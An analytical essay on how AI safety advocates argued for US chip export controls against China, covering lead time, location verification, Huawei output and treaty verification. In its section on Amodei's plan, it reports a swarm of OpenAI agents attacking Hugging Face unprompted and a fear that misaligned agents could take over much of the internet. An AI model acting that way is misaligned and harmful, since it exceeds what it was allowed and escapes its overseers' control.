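Safety advocates were already arguing from competition with China before they ran short of alternatives. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. Other advocates had made similar arguments years earlier. The lack of alternatives better explains why advocates put so much effort into chips afterwards.

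### More time for safety work

The main safety argument for staying ahead is that a company with a long lead can delay its next model to test it, study how it behaves and fix problems, without a competitor overtaking it. If a rival is close behind, the company may feel it has to release the model before that work is done.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." He thought the greatest danger was a close race in which democratic and authoritarian countries both gave up caution because each feared the other would get ahead.

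Amodei's reasoning is similar. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk asked him how someone who had warned about racing came to support export controls. "The two things aren't really opposed," he said, explaining that he was still concerned about a race and worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

The argument also explains why safety advocates might prefer chip controls to subsidies for American AI. Hausenloy distinguishes between speeding up the United States and obstructing China, and argues that officials who see a greater danger in AI itself lean toward obstruction. Both approaches can lengthen the American lead, but only speeding up the United States is meant to bring more powerful AI sooner.

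For chip controls to improve safety in this way, four things have to be true:

- The controls lengthen the lead.
- American companies use some of the extra time to slow down.
- The work they do in that time makes their models safer.
- No other American company uses the delay to overtake them.

The first condition has received most of the attention. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. Epoch counts from public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, so the article adds two months, for a lead of about nine months.

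Suppose better controls lengthened the lead to 12 months. The time gained for safety would depend on what American companies did with it.

| What American companies do | Slowdown with a 9-month lead | Slowdown with a 12-month lead | Gain for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| Use a third of the lead | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Keep 6 months in reserve and use the rest | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
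| Use the whole lead | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |

Under any of these policies, the gain is at most three months, and it is zero if the companies do not slow down. A longer lead might persuade a company to slow down when it otherwise would not have, which could produce a larger gain. But the company might equally use the extra security to pursue more ambitious models.

Adding three months to the American lead is not easy either. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months if they all add the same amount. At that rate, the ratio would have to rise from 16 to about 30 to add three months.

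Copying makes this harder because, according to the same estimate, Chinese developers make up about half of their 13-month disadvantage through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they could also make up half of any new disadvantage, the ratio would have to rise to nearly 60, meaning the controls would have to cut Chinese computing power by more than 70 percent while American computing power stayed the same. The remote access rule could contribute to that cut, because the estimate includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

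These calculations are rough, and other estimates differ widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and copied technology to keep the gap with the US to one or two years instead of four or five. If that is right, stricter enforcement could add far more than three months to the US lead.

The fourth condition gets less attention than it should. Several American companies share the lead over China. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer, it could delay for only one month before OpenAI caught up. Longer delays would require American companies to slow down together, which chip controls do nothing to bring about.

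One popular argument for the controls works against slowing AI development. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* warns that every chip sold to an adversary is one less for American firms. If so, keeping the chips at home gives American developers more computing power, which they could use to build advanced models sooner.

### How Amodei would use the lead

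In September 2026, Amodei proposed using some of the lead over China to give safety work time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, which would address competition between American companies. He says this step would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

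According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei thinks companies in democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed more. He wants the United States and its allies to widen that lead over the next three to five years by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access, and preventing the theft of model weights.

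The plan needs more time than the current lead provides. Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If China continues at its present speed, even a one-year delay would use up a 12-month lead, and would put China ahead if the lead is nine months.

Some of the extra time from the controls could come early, but most may arrive after Amodei thinks companies need it. He worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, while he expects the controls to widen the lead over several years.

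ChinaTalk's article argues that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, research and training data, so they might slow down too if American companies did. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait another six months to learn from it, so the gap might stay about the same.

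That example is about when companies release their models, though, not how quickly they build them. A release delay gives companies more time for testing before the public gets access, but does little about a model that becomes dangerous while its developer is still using it internally. Amodei's proposal goes further because it would make the models themselves improve more slowly. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce American companies' lead, but probably not eliminate it. By the arithmetic above, giving up half their computing power would shorten the lead by about three months.

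Amodei's goals are also in tension. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Taken literally, that would rule out any slowdown that let China catch up even slightly. The more sensible reading is that he wants to lengthen the lead through export controls and then use part of it to slow down.

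The US lead over China limits how much AI companies can slow down, but the safety benefit depends on their slowing down by at least some minimum amount. Amodei came closer to proposing such a minimum in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", or limits on how far AI systems could take over building the next generation. Such a law could make companies use their lead to slow down, which export controls cannot do.

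### Fewer companies to govern

Another safety argument is that rules are easier to make and enforce when only a few companies can build frontier AI. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could make models at or near the frontier, and that whether DeepSeek stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's success made the controls "even more existentially important".

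The argument assumes that the United States and its allies can regulate the remaining companies and will do so. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies should lead in AI because they can shape its rules and norms. The United States could impose binding safety rules on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has no such authority over DeepSeek. If Chinese companies were no longer at the frontier, American lawmakers would have less reason to fear that domestic rules would cause American companies to fall behind.

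However, removing one Chinese company would still leave several American ones competing with each other. New frontier developers could also emerge elsewhere. G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia can legally buy better chips than China can. The case for limiting the number of frontier developers would count against some of those sales, even though they can be defended as a way to beat China.

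A company behind the frontier can still do harm, because a dangerous capability is still dangerous when a Chinese model reaches it a year after the American models. Chinese models are also widely available. Chinese open-source models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, according to a Fortune report cited by Kumari. Once a developer has published a model, the number of people who could misuse it depends little on how many companies could have trained it.

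The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that appear first at the frontier, such as losing control of the world's most capable system. It is weaker for dangers like cyberattacks, which a somewhat older model might be able to carry out just as well. For these, export controls mainly give defenders more time to prepare.

### Tools for a later agreement

Avellar and Grunewald expect that some of the technology for enforcing export controls could also help countries check compliance with an international agreement on AI. Hausenloy describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which the United States would hold back its own development of superintelligence in exchange for agreements backed by inspections like those for nuclear weapons.

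Kumari reports that Amodei thinks any agreement with China would also need strong verification, or would have to be limited enough that cheating gave neither side a decisive military advantage. He mentions a ban on certain dangerous uses, testing for severe risks, a global standards body, and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. An agreement to slow AI development as a whole would be much harder, because each side could gain so much by breaking it.

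If the two countries agreed not to train any model above a certain size, inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country had, where they were, and whether anyone was using a large group of them for a prohibited training run. A chip register and location checks would help with the first two, but the third requires a way to tell what the chips are computing. The original Chip Security Act would have had the Commerce Department study such methods, but the July 2025 draft narrowed that study.

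A more basic difficulty is that the American system would track only American chips. If the export controls work, China will have fewer of those and more chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. A strict ban may therefore lengthen the American lead while making the tracking system less useful for checking what China does. An agreement would need a system that also covered Chinese chips and that Beijing trusted.

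Export controls would probably help a later agreement mainly by giving BIS and chip companies practice in keeping accurate registers, carrying out audits and detecting tampering. This experience has some value, but it is a modest reason to support the controls compared with the argument about time.

### The argument Congress would hear

Citing competition with China was also an effective way to win support. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Amodei and Pottinger began their 2025 article by noting that both parties agree the United States must lead in AI. Companies have also cited China to oppose AI regulation.

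Arguing from competition with China makes sense for safety advocates if members of Congress who fear China's military would pass the same chip controls as members who fear losing control of AI. This is mostly true of the Chip Security Act, because location checks work the same way whatever the reason for requiring them.

None of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's arguments for the bill concern loss of control, although its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety, is known for a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Action Fund says that the Chinese military uses American chips, and it compares selling them to selling F-35 fighter jets. It also mentions the surveillance of Uyghurs, American chips in Russian weapons, and the Trump administration's own plan to explore location verification.

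The Action Fund even presents the bill as a way to sell more chips abroad. It argues that officials must now choose between broad restrictions that drive customers to Chinese suppliers and larger exports that allow more smuggling. With location verification, BIS could approve more sales to trusted buyers. This argument should appeal to an administration that wants other countries to use American technology. The benefit for safety is less clear, since more exports would also let more companies abroad train advanced models.

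Leicht describes a related hope among some safety advocates in late 2025. The House Select Committee on China took the prospect of AGI seriously, which encouraged them to think that national security concerns could lead to rules on frontier AI. Leicht was skeptical, because members of Congress can easily propose ambitious bills when others have to govern.

### Conviction and tactics

It is easier to tell what advocates argued than whether they believed it. The evidence is best for Amodei, who has made the case for an American lead since his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published while Biden's executive order was still in force. He kept making it after he began to propose binding safety rules. In November 2026, he still wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If he had used the China argument only because nothing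 else was possible, he would have had less reason to keep using it by then.

His statement that chip controls "felt like all that was possible" concerns the choice of policies, not whether he believed that China was a threat. Anthropic has also given up some revenue for its position. Chhabra testified that it was the only frontier AI company to bar companies anywhere that are majority-owned by organizations based in restricted regions such as China. However, this policy also benefits Anthropic by making its models harder for competitors to copy.

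Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Soon after his essays appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. The fund profits from building more computing power in general, which does not require keeping chips from China. These financial interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they do not show that Amodei or Aschenbrenner is insincere.

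The advocacy groups' motives are less clear. The Action Fund chose arguments that would appeal to national security hawks, but its staff may believe those arguments too. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, but that does not show which reason for the bill mattered most to it.

A safety advocate can also support the controls without treating China as an enemy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. He also criticizes Amodei for accepting that the race will continue.

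## What safety advocates gained

Chip controls could have given safety advocates policies they wanted, slower AI progress in China, and tools for checking compliance with a future agreement to limit AI development.

Safety advocates can reasonably claim credit for one policy idea, location verification, which researchers worried about AI risk developed before it appeared in the Chip Security Act. China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only months behind, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. The tools for verifying an agreement can locate some chips but cannot yet determine what they are computing.

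### Who can claim the policy wins

Congressional leaders had reportedly cleared three chip bills for the annual defense bill by December 4, 2026, and safety groups had campaigned for at least two of them. However, other factors seem to have mattered more than the campaigns in advancing the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act.

The sponsors of those two bills pressed for action in November. Banks and Warren cited the scandal over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, and Ricketts cited Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House added the provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

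China hawks also lobbied for the Chip Security Act. FDD Action (2026) endorsed it in March as a way to stop smuggled chips from powering Chinese companies' models. Legis1, which tracks legislation, lists two safety groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, among the organizations active on the bill, along with Nvidia, Intel, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce. Thirty-one lobbying firms registered to work on it.

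AI companies also supported tighter controls. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* reports that Anthropic publicly supported all three bills and that OpenAI privately told lawmakers it favored tighter controls. OpenAI's public reasoning is close to the safety advocates'. The company says a lead in chips lets American developers pace frontier AI responsibly and gives governments time to strengthen oversight.

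OpenAI's support is some evidence that the safety argument has spread. But news of it came in November, when the Senate's defense bill already contained all three measures. OpenAI also competes with the Chinese developers that the bills would hold back.

The 2025 fights are a better test of the advocates' own strength. Advocates lost over the H20, the H200 and the GAIN AI Act, when Nvidia and the White House opposed them. In 2026 their arguments were much the same, but many more lawmakers were angry with Nvidia. Advocates seem able to strengthen a coalition, but there is little evidence that they could have won these votes without the China hawks.

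### How location verification reached Congress

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that aims to reduce risks from frontier AI, began publishing in 2023. It received its money through Rethink Priorities, a group linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its causes. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance.

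In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared ways to locate a chip. It advised against relying on GPS, because someone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment. It favored software that measures signal delay, and estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Later IAPS estimates for the servers alone are higher.

IAPS wanted to use location checks to detect AI training as well as chip smuggling. It suggested that regulators could find large groups of active chips in one region, which might mean that someone was training an AI model there, and roughly estimate the model's size. It also proposed combining the checks with a central chip registry, an idea it credited to two 2023 papers by Shavit and Baker.

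Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), includes provisions that correspond to most of IAPS's proposals.

| Idea | IAPS in 2024 | Bill as introduced in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Software that measures signal delay | Location verification for every covered chip, by any feasible technique |
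| Chip registry | A central list to compare with reported locations | Commerce may record each chip's location and user |
| Limits on smuggled chips | "Region locking" could disable or slow a chip | Commerce must study ways to change how smuggled chips function |
| Checks on use | Groups of active chips could reveal a training run | Commerce must study "workload verification methods" |
| Benefits for trade | Less need for country-wide bans and licenses | More flexible controls and larger shipments to partners |

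The similarity does not prove that the bill's drafters worked from the paper. Legis1 traces the bill to the House Select Committee on China, whose investigation of DeepSeek found that the company appeared to have used restricted Nvidia chips. Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-led the House bill, also had his own expertise as a physicist who had designed several chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*.

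IAPS researchers supplied much of the evidence in the debate. Erich Grunewald of IAPS co-wrote the estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund repeats that number in its case for the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites IAPS on how smugglers operate, what location verification would cost and how soon it could be ready.

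This evidence mattered because the chip industry said the technology might not work. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

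By then the idea of verifying chips' locations had spread well beyond safety groups. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to explore it, and in September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* described it as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. Before Huang's Senate hearing in December, Warren said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

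The bill became weaker as it gained support, because later versions allowed audits in place of signal checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text the House committee approved in March 2026 requires only "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for by moving chips. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case suggests the worry is reasonable.

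Location verification, which China hawks also wanted, survived best of the proposal's parts. Workload verification, which checks what chips compute, fared worse, though safety advocates had more reason than anyone else to want it. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology industry group ITI objected that even raising the possibility would make foreign customers worry about their privacy. Later drafts narrowed the study that was to cover workload verification.

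### China's share of computing power

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what researchers count. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the US share of AI supercomputing capacity at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. In the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, China has 5.5 percent of frontier AI chips.

The second figure could be too low, because Epoch does not know who owns every chip. China's share could be as high as 22 percent if all the small and unknown owners were Chinese, but that is very unlikely.

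American companies own most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data do not capture every owner, and these companies rent some of their chips to others.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their performance in practice. Even so, it makes some of the Action Fund's figures look outdated. The group says that China depends on the West for over 90 percent of its AI computing power and that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, but Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

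Statements by Chinese executives are consistent with a chip shortage. According to the Action Fund, DeepSeek's chief executive called export controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress, and Huawei's founder admitted its chips were a generation behind American ones. The Action Fund also says DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. These accounts are second-hand and come from a group that campaigns for tighter controls. The high prices Chinese companies pay for the H200 are more convincing evidence of a shortage.

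### How far behind the models are

A chip shortage helps safety advocates only if it slows the development of Chinese models. Two measurements from 2026 suggest that the gap between US and Chinese models is fairly small.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the frontier, a shorter gap than its seven-month average for Chinese models. The open-model estimate is an indirect measure of China's position. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the category also includes models from other countries and excludes any closed Chinese models.

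In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. This measure is closer to what safety advocates worry about, since hacking is one of the main dangers of advanced AI. But it covers only cyber tasks, and a model close to the frontier in hacking can be further behind in other areas, such as scientific research.

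Neither figure accounts for American companies' internal use of models before release. Both also measure a model's quality but not how many copies its developer can run. A Chinese company might match an American model after five months and still lack the chips to serve as many users or run as many AI agents at once. Controls could therefore substantially affect Chinese AI in ways these figures don't reflect.

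### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Judging what the controls achieved requires knowing how far behind Chinese models would be without them. A rough estimate can start from Chinese companies' orders for H200s, which may have exceeded two million. Adding two million chips to the 1.12 million in Epoch's count would multiply China's total by 2.8, or about one and a half doublings. If each doubling narrows the gap by about 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress's figures suggest, the extra chips would shorten it by about five months.

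That estimate is probably too high, because Chinese developers already offset about half of their disadvantage by training on the outputs of American models. The extra chips might then be worth only two or three months. On the other hand, many of the chips now in China are weaker than the H200, which would make the new ones more valuable. The calculation also assumes that Beijing would let in all the new chips, which it has not done.

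Smuggling and rented computing power make the controls look less effective than they would be with better enforcement. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The rule restricting rented computing power took effect only on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so the measurements from May and July do not reflect its effects.

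Other factors make the controls look more effective than they are. American companies have spent heavily on data centers, which would have increased their share of computing power even if China could buy American chips freely. Since 2025, Beijing's own limits on those chips have probably caused some of China's shortage too.

A chip shortage gives Chinese developers a strong reason to train models more efficiently, but American companies can copy any methods those developers publish, so the gains could help either side. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown an approach based on hardware, so controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow China.

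The small gap between Chinese and American models is some evidence that computing power does not decide everything. If it did, China, with 5 to 15 percent of it, should be more than a few months behind. But copying explains part of why the gap is so small. It is reasonable to think that the controls have slowed Chinese AI somewhat, though nobody has shown by how much.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

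If, as Huang argues, the controls help Huawei by sending it customers, any delay could be temporary, because the controls won't matter much once Huawei's chips are good enough.

Huawei's sales fit this account. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) also cites Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Huawei planned to double output of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, to about 600,000 in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). The Cairo Review essay cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign that Chinese companies are hard to hold back.

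Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei is growing from a very low base and that Nvidia is growing faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still finds Huawei's share of computing power falling.

| Year | Huawei AI chips assumed | Computing power compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
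| 2025 | 800,000 | 5 percent |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4 percent |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2 percent |

The assumption for 2026 looks generous, since Huawei's shipments in the first half of the year were on pace for about 1.1 million. The think tank adds that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. If 4 million chips equal 2 percent of that output, 80 million, a hundred times the 2025 figure, would equal about 40 percent.

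Epoch AI reaches a similar estimate of less than 4 percent for 2026. It identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as the main limit. Chinese factories make little of it, so Huawei also relies on stockpiled and smuggled supplies. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei is less short of factory capacity for the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend dies a month. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and a 910C contains more than one.

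Epoch expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030. After that, the main problem would be Huawei's weaker chips, which Epoch expects to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. So the reply to the self-sufficiency argument is strong for the next few years but less certain after that.

Huawei struggles to make better chips because export controls keep China from buying the best manufacturing equipment, and its memory supply is short partly because of the controls on high-bandwidth memory. The ban on chip sales, by contrast, helps Huawei by giving it customers. Someone worried about Chinese self-sufficiency could therefore oppose the ban on chips and still support strict limits on equipment.

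Huawei's small share is reassuring about the American lead, because that lead depends on relative computing power and Huawei is falling behind. It is less reassuring about the risk that someone uses Huawei's chips to train a dangerous model. The computing power needed to do that does not rise just because Nvidia sells more chips, and the table above shows Huawei's production growing fivefold in two years.

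### How chip tracking could support an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to require approval for training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, inspectors could use several methods to check compliance, including some from export enforcement. Some methods are much closer to ready than others.

| What inspectors need to know | Possible tools | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips each country has | A registry that follows chips from the factory | No general registry; the Chip Security Act would permit a US one |
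| Where the chips are | Inspections and signal-delay checks | Inspections in use; prototypes and Nvidia's software |
| What the chips are computing | Rerunning past work, classifying activity, limiting connections between chips | Mostly untested against a determined government |
| Whether there are hidden chips | Satellite images, power data, informants | Works for large sites, but poorly for small ones |

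Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a chip location registry, but only three include export controls on AI chips. One of the three, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), combines export controls with production limits, customer checks and hardware that caps a chip's total computation.

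Checking how a data center uses its chips is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and shows that the remaining chip time was too little for a forbidden training run.

At its full rated 16-bit speed, an H100 needs about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To prove that the data center stayed within the limit that month, its operator would have to account for at least 4.4 million of those hours, or 61 percent. Over six months, the operator would have to account for about 93 percent, because a developer could spread the run over the whole period.

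Inspectors could check the records by repeating some of the work in a data center that both countries trust. They could also classify activity from its power and network use. Ansari reports that one such method recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in that test were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who are.

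Scher and Thiergart consider limits on connections between chips especially promising. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data freely but allow very little data in or out of the group. The group could still run a finished model, because the text that users send and receive contains little data. Training a large model across many groups would be very slow, because the groups would have to exchange far more data.

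### What is still missing

American location checks are designed to let the United States track chips it has sold to other countries, but a treaty would require each side to check the other's chips. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so much of the inspection would have to take place in the United States. Export controls do not apply there, so enforcing them does not prepare American companies for inspection by China.

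China would also have to trust the mechanism. IAPS stresses that delay-based checks let an owner prove roughly where a chip is without allowing invasive monitoring. But in the same paper, IAPS discusses adding remote locks later, which is the kind of hidden control that Chinese officials accused Nvidia of building into the H20. Scher and Thiergart also point out that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location, and a government would have far more resources for this than a smuggler.

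A treaty's chip registry would have to include Chinese-made chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would track every new chip from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production. China would have to let inspectors into the industry it is building to escape American control. Inspectors might use external equipment for chips without suitable security features, but researchers have not established whether that would work in every case.

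Recent papers agree more about what to build than about how soon it will be ready. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and concludes that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters that count a chip's operations, are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods they describe to need years of research, but they are more hopeful overall. They argue that, with enough political will, inspectors who can enter data centers could do much of what the missing technology would do.

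Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If algorithms improve until a few hundred chips are enough for a dangerous model, there would be too many buildings to search. Tracking chips from the factory avoids much of this search, which is a good reason to start a registry before there is a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald argue that smuggled chips would also complicate a future agreement because they are hard to trace or recover.

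The controls might also give China a reason to negotiate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, argues this in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks stronger controls and action against smuggling would improve the American position if the United States ever wanted an AI treaty. Using the controls this way would require a president willing to trade chips for safety commitments. In 2025, the Trump administration instead used the H20 chip to bargain for rare-earth minerals.

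## What it cost them

Safety advocates may have harmed their own cause by using the China-competition argument. Critics, some of whom also worry about catastrophic AI risk, say it helped the industry oppose regulation, made cooperation with Beijing harder, and exposed the advocates to attacks on their motives. They also say it focused on Chinese buyers while American companies were building the most powerful systems.

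The industry cited the race with China to argue against regulation, but it began citing that race years before most safety advocates did. The US and China agreed to hold talks on AI in 2026 even though the chip controls stayed in place. The best-supported criticism is that the controls do nothing about how American companies train and run their models.

### The race argument against regulation

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, was the first US proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. The campaign is therefore not evidence that the China argument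 decided the outcome.

In Washington, IBM and Meta led a lobbying effort against strict safety rules on the same grounds. After months of talking with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, said in April 2024 that requiring licenses for frontier AI was "the wrong path".

In 2025, the argument became federal policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei instead concluded from DeepSeek that chip controls mattered even more.

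The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. In its comments on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The same argument appeared in the fight over state AI laws. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Leading the Future, a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China. After Congress declined to block state AI laws in 2025, Trump used an executive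 order that December to direct the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he thinks that the race with China largely explains why Washington leaves the companies alone, and that only a US–China agreement would make it possible to control them.

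California and New York both passed AI transparency laws while the industry was warning about China, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But these laws mainly require disclosure, which is less than SB 1047 would have required.

### Whether advocates made it stronger

Technology companies were making the argument about competition with China without help from safety advocates. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US intelligence officials for billions in public money in 2017, claiming that China already had its own "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

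*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry and that several senators then repeated the point. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reports that industry and national security figures also cited this rivalry to resist antitrust and privacy rules, which are not mainly about catastrophic risk.

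The officials who loosened the rules in 2025 also had a different race in mind from the race to AGI that worried Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. That goal calls for selling chips widely and regulating lightly, and it does not depend on anything safety advocates said about AGI.

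Advocates may still have made the industry's argument harder to challenge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says that both parties, the government and civil society share the view that the United States must not lose the AI race, so no rule may slow it down much. Altman asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Safety groups were well placed to dispute the premise that the United States must not lose, but several were using it to argue for chip controls.

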